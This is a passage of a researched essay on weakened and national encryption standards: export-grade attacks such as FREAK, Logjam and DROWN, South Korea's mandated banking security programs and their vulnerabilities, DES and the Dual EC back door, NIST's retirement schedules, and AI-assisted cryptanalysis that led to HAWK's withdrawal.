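
### FREAK and Logjam

In a downgrade attack, somebody who controls part of the network between two parties, such as a Wi-Fi access point, makes them use a weaker method than the best one both support. Researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed one called FREAK on 3 March 2015. It works in four steps:

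1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA, and the attacker changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit key and signs it with its genuine long-term key.
3. The browser should reject this key, because it did not ask for one. Apple's TLS software and OpenSSL, a code library that Android used, had a bug that made them accept it.
4. The browser encrypts its secret with the weak key. An attacker who has factored the key can read the secret and then everything else in the connection.

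At the end of a handshake, the two sides exchange check values to reveal tampering. The check did not help, because the values are calculated from all the messages and the secret, so an attacker who knows the secret can forge them.

Factoring a 512-bit key took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing, according to Green, too long to do while a browser is connecting. But generating RSA keys is slow, so many servers made one export key at startup and used it for every visitor until the next restart. An attacker could therefore factor the key in advance. Scans found that 36.7% of 14 million sites with trusted certificates accepted export RSA. One was the NSA's public website, on which the researchers demonstrated the attack.

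The attack also required the victim's browser to have the bug. Adrian reports that 18% of 1.2 million page loads on a test site came from vulnerable software, although visitors to such a site are not typical users. The share of trusted sites that accepted export RSA fell to 6.5% within a week of the disclosure and to 1.8% within about a year.

Logjam, disclosed in May 2015, was a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman that did not need a bug in the browser. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, traced it to the protocol. The server signs the prime and its own half of the exchange, but the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite. If an attacker changes the browser's request to an export one, the browser receives a correctly signed 512-bit prime and cannot tell that the server meant it for an export connection. Its only defence is to refuse short primes,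 but most browsers at the time accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits.

To break a connection, the attacker has to find the server's secret number. Most of that work depends only on the prime, and more than 92% of the affected popular sites used one of two primes. The team spent a week on each prime, using about 89,000 processor-core hours. After that, breaking a connection took a median of 70 seconds. Several browsers timed out after a minute, but the team could keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely by sending warning messages that the browser ignored.

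Logjam affected 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular, and 3.4% of all sites with trusted certificates. It affected fewer servers than FREAK, but breaking each connection took far less work because the attacker could reuse a week of computation against every server with the same prime.

### How DROWN reached users of modern software

FREAK and Logjam both interfere with the victim's handshake. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, March 2016) describes an attack that can work without interfering with the victim's connection. The attacker records about 1,000 ordinary connections that use RSA and then gets a server to help decrypt one of them.

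The method works because an attacker can alter an RSA-encrypted message without knowing what it says. To encrypt a message *m*, the browser calculates *m*ᵉ, where *e* is public, and keeps the remainder *c* after division by *N*. Multiplying *c* by *s*ᵉ, where *s* is a number the attacker chooses, gives a valid encryption of *m* × *s*. So the attacker can make many altered versions of a recorded message and send them to a server. Most decrypt to nonsense, but a few happen to have the correct format. Each one the attacker identifies narrows the range of possible values for *m*.

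Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack of this kind in 1998, and programmers responded by making servers hide whether a message had the correct format. If the format is wrong, the server makes up a random key and continues as usual. Export-grade encryption in SSLv2 defeats this precaution. The server immediately replies with data encrypted under the key it has just obtained, and since only 40 bits of that key are secret, the attacker can find them by trying every possibility. The attacker then sends the same message again. If the format was correct, the server uses the same 40 bits both times; otherwise it makes up new ones.

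The attack takes about 40,000 connections to the server and 2⁵⁰ trial encryptions, about as many as a thousand complete searches for a 40-bit key. Aviram and colleagues did it in under eight hours on rented computers for $440. It decrypts only one of the thousand recorded connections, and the attacker cannot choose which. That may be enough, because a single connection can contain a password.

Users could not protect themselves by updating their browsers. Hardly any modern browser could use SSLv2, but a server's RSA key could decrypt messages under both the old protocol and the new one, so supporting SSLv2 put newer connections at risk. Many organisations also used one key for several servers, so a neglected mail server that supported SSLv2 could expose connections to a well-maintained website. The researchers found that 17% of secure web servers supported SSLv2 themselves, and that including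 shared keys raised the vulnerable share to 33%, or 11.5 million servers.

Administrators could also be wrong about which ciphers their servers accepted, because a bug in OpenSSL let an attacker select export ciphers that the administrator had switched off. Another OpenSSL bug, present from 1998 to early 2015, let an attacker complete a faster version of DROWN in under a minute on one processor core. 26% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable to this attack.

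Servers were repaired more slowly after DROWN than after FREAK. Adrian found that 28% of secure web servers were still vulnerable 25 days after the disclosure. By 2019 the testing service SSL Labs put the share at 1.2%. The discoverers showed that servers were exposed to attack, but they knew of no use of DROWN before they published it, and nobody has shown that criminals exploited it.

### Dividing the blame

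All three attacks needed an option that existed only because of the export rules. Adrian writes that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before the designers drafted SSLv3. The same is true of Logjam and the general form of DROWN. The rules also complicated the software. Programmers had to write a second, weak path through each handshake and keep it separate from the strong one, and some got this wrong.

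A commenter on Green's article disagreed and blamed FREAK on two programming faults: browsers accepted a key they had not asked for, and servers used one key for too long. The commenter argued that servers offered weak encryption because some visitors would otherwise have had none, and that government websites have to serve people with old computers. This account of FREAK is accurate, but Logjam worked against browsers that followed the protocol correctly.

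The designers of TLS share the responsibility, because the law required short keys in exported products but did not require a weak handshake to look the same as a strong one. Adrian and colleagues say that a signature covering the cipher suite would have prevented this whole family of attacks. They add that Schneier and Wagner had already described a related weakness in SSL 3.0, so the designers of TLS 1.0 could have known about it.

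The people who maintained the software and the servers are mostly to blame for how long the export options lasted. After January 2000, US law no longer gave them a reason to keep export suites. When FREAK became public, more than four-fifths of the trusted sites that accepted export RSA stopped within a week. Few visitors can have depended on it, and operators could have switched it off years earlier with little disruption. The standards body was also slow, formally deprecating SSLv2 only in 2011, 16 years after Netscape released it.

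Export officials deserve most of the blame for creating the weak options but much less for their survival, because they had no authority over what web servers offered. After they made a weak mode a condition of selling abroad, it became part of a worldwide standard, so they could not remove it by changing the regulation.

### The TEA1 radio cipher and what remains

Buyers of Netscape's export browser could find out that it used 40-bit keys, but buyers of some professional radios could not find out how strong their encryption was. Police forces, railways and power companies in many countries use TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s. ETSI, the European body that wrote it, kept the encryption methods secret. It reserved one cipher, TEA2, for European emergency services and provided another, TEA1, for more general sale.

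In July 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue disclosed that TEA1, one of the ciphers its researchers had extracted from a radio they bought, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which the researchers could search in about a minute on ordinary hardware. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export control rules had determined the cipher's strength.

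A purchasing rule that demanded an 80-bit key would have accepted TEA1. The buyer could not have discovered the problem by testing either, since a radio with a reduced key works the same as one with a full key. Radio networks also stay in service for decades. Some operators add a second layer of encryption to TETRA's, but in August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one such product reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

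Export-grade encryption has almost disappeared from the web. OpenSSL dropped the export suites in 2016. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, has no export suites or RSA key exchange. It also has the server sign the handshake up to that point, including the choice of cipher suite. The main browsers stopped accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by default in 2020. The export-grade encryption that remains is mostly in old equipment that nobody updates. The US government still controls encryption exports, although exceptions now cover most commercial products. The controls on its list still begin above 56 bits for ordinary keys and 512 bits for RSA.

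## South Korea's compulsory banking security software

The American limit on exported encryption also led the South Korean government to develop a national cipher. The government later required online banking customers to use certificates and security programs that no browser supplied. This legal requirement ended in 2015. In October 2026 almost half of the country's banks still made customers install security programs, three years after North Korean hackers exploited flaws in such programs.

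### A national cipher and a national certificate

A South Korean government agency developed the cipher, called SEED, in 1998. It has a 128-bit key. Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011), in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, explain SEED as a response to the export limits. Yun, Jeong and colleagues, in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2025), add that the government wanted to protect domestic industry and encourage research on encryption. Neither study found fault with the cipher itself, but standard browsers did not support it, so customers had to install extra software.

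The Digital Signature Act of 1999 gave a digital signature the same legal force as a handwritten one if it was backed by a certificate from a government-designated authority. The certificate identifies the signer by connecting their name to a public key, and the signer uses a matching private key that nobody else should have. By the end of 2000, twenty banks offered services based on these "accredited certificates". In 2002 the government made the certificates compulsory for online banking and shopping.

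To get a certificate, a customer passed an online identity check using a program downloaded from the bank's website. The program saved the certificate and its private key on the customer's hard disk or a USB stick, and encrypted the key with a password. The bank's or shop's web page then had to access those files for every later transfer or purchase.

### Dependence on Internet Explorer

Browsers run code from every site a user visits, including hostile ones, so they normally confine it to a sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the computer's files and devices. ActiveX, a Microsoft technology, let a web page run ordinary Windows programs with access to both, but it depended on Internet Explorer. Kim and colleagues attribute the choice of ActiveX to the banks and security companies, which built for the browser most people already had, while Yun and colleagues attribute it to the government.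 The choice meant that anyone who wanted to bank online needed Microsoft's browser and operating system.

In 2010 more than 90% of South Koreans browsed with Internet Explorer, while about half of users in the United States and Europe had moved to other browsers. South Koreans could not bank or shop on their smartphones. Some Linux users restarted their computers in Windows to bank online. Customers also went without improvements in competing browsers, such as Chrome, which ran each tab as a separate process to contain malicious code.

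### The 2005 theft and the rule that followed

South Korea's first theft by hacking an online bank happened in 2005. The thief used a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, to learn the password protecting a customer's certificate, then took money from the account. A stronger cipher would not have helped, because the keylogger captured the password before it was encrypted.

The government responded in 2006 by amending its Electronic Financial Supervisory Regulations. Customers now had to install security programs, including software against intruders and keyloggers. Officials had identified a real threat, but they named the type of product that should deal with it. The programs that banks require today fall into four types:

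- Certificate managers find the customer's certificate and use the private key to sign transactions, so they need to read files.
- Firewalls watch network traffic and can block data sent by unknown programs, so they need to see what other software on the computer is doing.
- Keystroke encryption programs intercept each keystroke in the keyboard's driver, deep in the operating system, and pass it in encrypted form to the bank's page, which decrypts it.
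- Anomaly detection programs collect network addresses, hardware serial numbers and other details, so that the bank can notice a login from an unfamiliar computer or country. Browsers withhold most of these details from websites.

A sandboxed web page cannot do any of this, so the programs have to run outside the sandbox, with more power over the computer than a page has, and still take instructions from pages. If one of them carries out instructions from a hostile page, the browser's protections no longer help.

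### Korean banks compared with British and American ones

Kim and colleagues compared the Korean system with two British banks and one American bank.

| | Korean banks | UK bank A | UK bank B | US bank C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Own protocols, using SEED | TLS | TLS | TLS |
| Proof of identity, besides a password | One-time code; private key in a file | One-time code | Secret key in a device | One-time code |
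| Signed transactions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Antivirus and firewall | Compulsory | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Keystroke encryption | Compulsory | Optional | None | None |

The Korean banks had the most protections, but Kim and colleagues concluded that these offered "at best a modest improvement". The banks had not published the protocols that set up their encrypted connections, so outside experts could not check them as they had checked TLS. Users' private keys were also poorly protected. In a 2008 government survey, only 1.8% of 849 respondents kept theirs in a hardware token such as a smartcard. The others kept theirs on a disk or a USB stick, protected only by a password. About 63% used the same or a similar password for other services.

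Criminals had already shown that the signatures added little security. Two hackers in China stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts after capturing the owners' passwords with keyloggers. The passwords also let them use the owners' private keys and sign as the customers.

Malware can also change the payment without stealing the key. It shows the customer the intended transfer but gives the signing program a different one, which the customer unknowingly signs. Even a hardware token can't prevent this without its own trustworthy display, which most Korean tokens lacked. The compulsory firewall ran only during a banking session, so malware could wait until the customer logged off before sending anything out. According to figures that Kim and colleagues cite, antivirus programs caught between 5% and 46% of malware soon after its release.

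In January 2010 they also ran an online survey of 401 volunteers. Of the 379 who had used a Korean online bank, about 69% always or usually felt uncomfortable with it, and 25 people complained of crashes after installing the plugins. Of the 80 who had also banked online in another country, 56 preferred the foreign service, mostly because it was simpler or more compatible with web standards. None of them gave security as the main reason. Among the 24 who preferred the Korean service, 14 said it felt more secure.

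People with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer for the first survey. After reviewers asked who the respondents were, the researchers recruited another 261 users that September and got similar answers. But the people who could compare Korean and foreign banks were younger and better educated than the general public, and about half of them used a browser other than Internet Explorer when not banking. The surveys are good evidence that the software annoyed people who knew an alternative. They cannot show whether it prevented fraud, and South Korea did not publish the full bank fraud figures that might have shown this.

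Kim and colleagues recommended a performance-based rule. The regulator would require that customers not lose money to fraud, and the banks would choose the security techniques. A bank that must reimburse every victim has good reason to check whether its security software works.

### Repeal in 2015

The legal duty ended because of problems with access and compatibility rather than fraud. Foreigners had trouble getting accredited certificates, so they could not use Korean online banks. Smartphones had spread, and in 2015 Microsoft introduced its Edge browser without ActiveX. That year the government removed the obligations to use accredited certificates and to install security programs. A revision of the Digital Signature Act ended the certificates' special legal status on 10 December 2020. Banks could still accept them, under the name "joint certificates", on equal terms with private ones.

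The security companies rebuilt their products to work without ActiveX. The new version is an ordinary program that starts with the computer and keeps running as a small web server on the customer's machine. When the customer opens the bank's site, the page tries to connect to this server and, if it can't, sends the customer to an installation page. Once the program is running, the page can make it read a file or encrypt keystrokes. This ended the dependence on Internet Explorer but kept the old design, in which a web page controls software outside the browser's sandbox.

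Yun and colleagues checked the 17 leading banks. Thirteen told customers they had to install the software, and 11 blocked logins without it. In a survey of 400 people, matched to the country's internet users by age and sex, 378 had banked online. About 97% of them had installed the software for a bank, and the rest were unsure. Of all 400, 59% said they did not understand what it does. Only 15% knew that it runs all the time, and nobody identified the anomaly detection that most banks require.

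The team also inspected the computers of 48 volunteers and found an average of nine such programs per computer. One computer had 24, and only two people had none. More than half of the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier, which confirms that old versions stay on people's computers for years. The average may not hold for the whole country, because most of the volunteers were in their twenties and the team recruited them through its own institution and social networks.

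### Nineteen flaws in seven programs

Yun and colleagues studied seven of the compulsory programs and found 19 vulnerabilities, which they reported to government agencies and the vendors in early 2024. Some were ordinary programming errors, but many resulted from the design.

Two of the keystroke encryption programs could be turned into keyloggers. The bank's page has to decrypt what the customer types, so the programs let the page influence how the typing is encrypted. A hostile page could give similar instructions and read what the customer types, even in other programs. Pages can also switch the protection off, so that typing doesn't stay scrambled after the customer leaves the bank's site, and a hostile page could do the same.

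Another group of flaws came from a workaround for a browser restriction. In 2015 browsers did not let a secure page contact an unencrypted server, even one on the same computer. The local program therefore needed a certificate that the browser would accept, but no public certificate authority would issue one for a customer's own machine. Each vendor created its own authority and made the customer's computer trust it. A computer that trusts an authority accepts the certificates it signs for any website. One vendor had left its authority's private key inside the program. The researchers extracted the key and used it to make a certificate for google.com, which would let an attacker on a public Wi-Fi network impersonate Google to anyone who had installed the program. Five of the seven products left the authority in place when uninstalled. The major browsers have since dropped the restriction,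 so this workaround, too, is no longer needed.

Another pair of flaws in one program let a malicious web page install and run software on a visitor's computer. The anomaly detection also had a basic weakness because it relied on information from the computer of whoever was logging in. A thief could alter that information before the program encrypted and sent it. The researchers showed on a demonstration site that they could get around a bank's block on high-risk countries this way.

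Attackers had already found other flaws in this kind of software. Yun and colleagues report that in 2023 North Korean hackers used such flaws to spread malware and compromised 61 institutions. South Korea's National Cyber Security Center issued several warnings that year, some about named products. The programs were an attractive target because the same few were on most of the country's computers, including government ones.

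Repairs were slow. The vendors agreed that the keystroke encryption had a design flaw but said they could not remove the feature, because banks' websites depended on it. Instead, they restricted which sites could give the program instructions, which reduces the risk but does not fix the flaw. One vendor's first attempt blocked only the address the researchers had used in their demonstration. Customers get the software from their banks, not its makers, so an update reaches them only once their bank offers it. Nine institutions were offering nine versions of one product, the oldest from February 2019 and the newest from August 2023.

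### Why banks kept the software

The programs are still in use 11 years after the duty to install them ended, which is longer than the nine years the duty lasted. Yun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the cost of switching. Banks have built the programs into their websites over many years, and removing one means changing a payment system that works. This is a case of lock-in, in which people keep using a technique because leaving it is costly, even though better ones exist. One better technique is WebAuthn, a web standard that lets people log in with a private key through the browser itself.

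The vendors have little reason to push for change, because they sell to the banks rather than to the people who have to put up with the programs. A single bank cannot solve the problem for its customers either, since many of them have accounts elsewhere and would still need similar programs.

Liability probably matters as well, although neither study measured it. After a theft, a bank that required the usual programs can tell a court or a regulator that it took the same precautions as its competitors. A bank that dropped them would have to defend its own judgement, even if its customers were safer. It might also worry about how customers would react, since 44% of the people Yun and colleagues surveyed considered the software somewhat or very helpful.

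Banks and regulators can also make a serious argument for the programs themselves. TLS protects data on its way to the bank, but it does not protect a customer whose computer is already infected, as in 2005. Many people will not install protection unless they have to. Kim and colleagues accept that the plugins may stop simple malware, and one of the British banks in their comparison offered keystroke encryption. Details of a customer's computer can also help a bank notice that somebody else is using the account, unless the thief knows how to falsify them.

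The argument is weakest for keystroke encryption. Malware that can record keystrokes usually has enough control of the computer to also read the bank's page, where the keystrokes appear decrypted. The flaws also weaken the argument for all the programs, because every customer who installs one takes on its risks, including those who already have good protection. If the programs were optional, customers who wanted them could still install them.

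### Official action in 2025 and 2026

According to a 2024 Boan News headline that Yun and colleagues cite, South Korea would allow AES, the international standard cipher, from 2026. Browsers already support AES, so the change weakens the original reason for making customers install encryption software. Banks can still require the firewalls, keystroke encryption and anomaly detection, whatever cipher they use.

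In September 2025 the National Security Office, part of the president's staff, said it planned to improve South Korea's "Galapagos" security environment, meaning one developed in isolation from the rest of the world. Asia Business Daily reported that the office's plans included restrictions on software connected with financial and public institutions. On 22 October the government announced a broader security plan. Asia Business Daily's *Security Inspections for 1,600 IT Systems* describes immediate inspections, including of 261 systems in the financial sector, and heavier penalties for companies that delay reporting a break-in.

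A year later, on 22 October 2026, the lawmaker Son Myung-soo told a parliamentary hearing that nine of the country's 19 banks still required customers to install security programs, according to 임 (2026), in *은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로* ("Bank security programs are a route for hackers"), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Yun and colleagues had found that 11 of 17 did, so the practice may be slowly declining, although the two counts cover different sets of banks. Son also cited the 19 vulnerabilities that Yun's team found. Lee Chan-jin, the head of the Financial Supervisory Service, replied that his agency would discuss improvements with the ministries and regulators concerned, but he did not commit to ending the requirement.

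Meanwhile, the authorities are trying to find flaws in the existing software sooner. The Financial Security Institute will reward people who report flaws, including those in programs that financial companies distribute to customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Launches 2026 Financial Sector Software Vulnerability Reporting Reward Program* (2026).

The hearing followed a series of break-ins at South Korean banks that autumn. Son said that inspectors had found 22 vulnerabilities on servers connected with one affected bank's anomaly detection program, but nobody has established that they caused the leak. In several cases the attackers got in through systems for staff and sales agents. *업무망 전수점검* ("Full inspection of business networks"; 이, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank, for example, lost the data of more than 25,000 people through a system connected with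 its loan agents. Until then, banks had concentrated their security on the systems that customers use. No program on a customer's computer could have stopped an attacker who entered through the bank's staff systems.

On 18 November 2026 the Financial Services Commission proposed amending the same regulations that had prescribed customers' security programs in 2006. The amendment would add duties concerning the companies' own systems. Large financial companies would have to check for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once, and all financial companies would have to keep a complete list of their IT equipment and systems, according to 도 (2026), *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대* ("Security checks at large financial firms to double to twice a year"). The Commission wants the amendment to take effect in the first quarter of 2027.

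## US federal encryption standards: DES and Dual EC

South Korea's national cipher was sound, and the trouble came from the software customers needed to use it. The United States had adopted its own national cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), two decades earlier, and critics could calculate its weakness from the start. DES remained a federal standard from 1977 until 2005, seven years after a civil liberties group built a machine that broke it in under three days. Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006, probably contained a deliberate back door, and NIST kept it for six years after two researchers publicly explained how such a back door would work. NIST has handled other replacements much better, but events in late 2026 have made its timetable for the next one out of date.

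### The 56-bit key

The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for proposals for a federal cipher in 1973 and again in 1974. IBM submitted one based on an earlier design with a 128-bit key, and the Bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. The Bureau published the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), FIPS 46, in January 1977. Federal agencies that chose to encrypt sensitive but unclassified data then had to use hardware implementations of DES unless they obtained a waiver.

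Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford University, had objected to the key length while DES was still a draft. In June 1977 they published a design for a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try all the keys in

2⁵⁶ / 10¹² ≈ 72,000 seconds

or 20 hours, and on average would find the right one in ten. They put the price at $20 million, or about $5,000 per key if the machine ran for five years. The Bureau's own workshop on the question had expected such a machine to cost more and arrive later. Both sides knew that chips would get cheaper, so they were really arguing about how many years DES had left.

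### Four renewals

The Bureau had undertaken to review DES every five years. In 1983 it renewed the standard unchanged, having found no reason to replace it.

Before the next review, the NSA announced it would stop endorsing DES products. It wanted companies to use secret ciphers that it would supply in sealed hardware. Banks, which relied on DES for money transfers and cash machines, objected that they had no adequate alternative and that withdrawal would leave many organisations unprotected. The Bureau accepted this argument and renewed DES in January 1988.

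In December 1993 NIST judged that DES was still adequate for unclassified data and renewed it again, this time allowing software versions. It noted that the cipher would be over 20 years old at the 1998 review and promised to consider stronger alternatives then. Earlier that year Michael Wiener, a Canadian cryptographer, had published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. The government offered a stronger cipher called Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key, but few companies wanted it. Skipjack was secret, and it came in chips whose keys the government could obtain from two agencies that held them in escrow.

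In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, finished a machine that cost less than $250,000. Its roughly 1,800 custom chips tested 90 billion DES keys a second, fast enough to try every key in about nine days. It found the key to a challenge message in 56 hours, after searching a quarter of the keys. In January 1999, the EFF machine and about 100,000 volunteers' computers solved another challenge in just over 22 hours.

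NIST responded that it could no longer support DES for many applications. It still renewed the standard in October 1999, because agencies owned a lot of DES equipment and a successor was not ready. NIST now accepted DES only in existing systems and preferred Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys. On 19 May 2005 NIST withdrew the standard, saying DES no longer protected federal information adequately. Agencies had two more years to stop using it.

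The banks' argument was a good reason to keep DES in 1988, but also to start work on a successor. NIST's eventual contest for one took less than five years, so a contest begun in 1988 could have produced a replacement by the time Wiener published his design.

Apart from its key length, DES was an excellent cipher. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that easily broke several other ciphers. Breaking DES with it takes 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker, so trying every key is more practical. IBM's Don Coppersmith later revealed that the designers had known of the technique in 1974 and had strengthened DES against it, but kept this secret at the NSA's request. Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, is a more effective attack on DES, but it requires about 70 terabytes of data in both plain and encrypted form, all encrypted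 under one key.

DES also gave banks, equipment makers and agencies a common cipher, so their systems could work together. Because the Bureau published the full design, academics could study it, and much of what they know about building ciphers comes from that work. A performance-based rule might have avoided the short key, but in 1977 few buyers could have judged whether a company's own secret cipher was secure.

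### How two fixed points can hide a key

A strong cipher is useless if an attacker can predict its keys. Computers make keys with a random number generator, which stretches a small amount of true randomness into as many numbers as programs need. In June 2006, NIST approved four generators in Special Publication 800-90. One of them, Dual EC, was roughly a thousand times slower than the others.

Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, a type of mathematical curve on which one can multiply a point by a whole number to get another point. The multiplication is quick, but the security of the method depends on nobody being able to work backwards from the two points to the number. The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator repeats three steps:

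1. It starts with a secret number *s*.
2. It calculates *s* × *Q* and outputs the horizontal coordinate of that point, leaving out 16 bits.
3. It calculates *s* × *P*, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the new *s*.

Suppose that the person who chose the points first picked a secret number *d* and then set *P* = *d* × *Q*. This person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recovers the point *s* × *Q*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

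*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

This is the point from which the generator takes its next secret number. A few bytes of the next output confirm which guess was right, and the person can then calculate everything the generator will produce. Anyone else would have to find *d* from *P* and *Q*, which is supposed to be infeasible. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell whether anybody knows *d*.

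A simple precaution is to derive the points from a published seed by a fixed procedure, so that nobody can choose how *P* and *Q* are related. The NSA, which supplied the points for Dual EC, did not do this.

### From warning to withdrawal

Several people involved in the standard saw the problem early. In 2004 NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where *Q* came from, according to emails that NIST released in 2014. A contributor to the draft replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating it in a way others could check. In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian elliptic-curve cryptography company, filed a patent application that described the back door and ways to prevent it.

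In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave the public warning in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They demonstrated that someone who knew *d* needed only about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict its later output. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and recommended generating new points or leaving out more than 16 bits of each coordinate. Leaving out half of each coordinate, for example, would give an attacker 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try instead of 65,536.

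NIST kept the generator and its points. An appendix to the standard told implementers how to generate their own points, but it required products needing FIPS 140 validation to use the listed ones. OpenSSL's developers asked about this and learned that a validated product could not use its own points. Companies could still get validation with any of the other three generators, but a company that chose Dual EC and wanted to sell to the government had to use the points that Shumow and Ferguson had warned about.

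OpenSSL's developers added Dual EC only because a paying sponsor wanted every generator in the standard. Their version passed validation, although a bug made it fail whenever a program tried to use it. Nobody reported the bug for years, so presumably hardly anyone had tried. RSA Security made Dual EC the default in a toolkit it sold to other software companies. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the company had done so under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA Security denied ever intending to weaken its products.

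On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's efforts to weaken commercial encryption. The New York Times wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness that the Microsoft researchers found. Within days NIST advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final version in June 2015. In 2014 a panel of outside experts reviewed NIST's work and told it to hire more cryptographers, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

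Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence that the NSA had a back door is circumstantial, though strong. Firewalls made by the American company Juniper Networks proved that such a back door could be used. Juniper had built Dual EC into them with its own *Q*. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software, and researchers discovered that somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one in 2012. Juniper had said that a second generator processed the output of Dual EC before it left the device, which would have blocked the attack, but Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found in 2016 that a programming error skipped this step. The firewall sent out raw Dual EC output at the start of each encrypted connection, so anyone who knew the number behind the new *Q* could decrypt recorded traffic. The intruders only had to change one constant to make this possible,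 without adding any suspicious new function.

### Open contests and dated retirement

NIST had already found a better way to choose a cipher. In January 1997 it announced a public contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. Entries had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and the winner had to be free for anyone to use. Fifteen teams from around the world qualified, then spent two years attacking each other's designs at open conferences. Cryptographers found serious flaws in one entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in November 2001 published it as the standard. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher in the 25 years since.

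NIST also began to announce in advance when it would stop approving an algorithm. As the security company Encryption Consulting explains, NIST keeps the approval status of algorithms and key lengths in one document, SP 800-131A, so it can retire an algorithm without rewriting every standard that mentions it. NIST first deprecates an algorithm, which discourages its use but still permits it. At a later date NIST disallows the algorithm, and systems that have to follow its standards can no longer use it.

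| Algorithm | Early published evidence of weakness | NIST set an end date in | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 cost estimate | 2005 | May 2007 |
| SHA-1 in digital signatures | 2005 theoretical attack | 2006 | End of 2013, originally 2010 |
| Triple DES with three keys | 2016 practical attack | 2019 | End of 2023 |
| SHA-1 in other uses | 2005 theoretical attack | 2022 | End of 2030 |

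Triple DES has long enough keys, but it encrypts data in blocks of only 64 bits. After about 34 gigabytes under one key, two encrypted blocks are likely to match by chance, which reveals something about the contents. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used such matches to recover a login cookie from about 785 gigabytes of web traffic. The next year, NIST cut the amount of data it allowed under one key. It later set an end date for Triple DES, with an exception for reading old files.

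SHA-1 is a hash function that reduces a file to a 160-bit fingerprint, and a digital signature covers only the fingerprint. If someone can make two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Chinese researchers showed in 2005 that this took less work than the designers intended, and researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first such pair in 2017. NIST's ban on new SHA-1 signatures came three years late, but three years before anybody had a working attack. DES equipment remained in approved use for nearly nine years after the EFF's machine broke DES.

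### HAWK

The largest replacement so far is in public-key cryptography, which browsers and servers use to agree on keys and check signatures. Almost all of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could break both. Chen (2026), a NIST cryptographer, notes that the agency's project to find post-quantum replacements, which should resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers, is now ten years old. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. It also ran another contest to widen the choice of signature schemes, in which HAWK reached the third round.

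HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could use a certain kind of symmetry in the grid, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of its model Claude Mythos Preview worked together and found one in about 60 hours of work, for roughly $100,000. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management.

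For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of its appeal. A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical method, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Anthropic had sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme before the end of July, as *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports from NIST's status page.

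Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the evaluation worked as it should. No agency had bought HAWK and no product depended on it, so withdrawing it did not harm users. The contest had also eliminated weak schemes before AI could help. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, an earlier candidate. But experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without noticing the symmetry behind the flaw, and researchers can use the same models to attack algorithms already in use. In the AES work that Anthropic published alongside HAWK, the model sped up the best attack on a seven-round version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The full ten-round cipher is unaffected. The model took a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

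### The 2030 and 2035 dates

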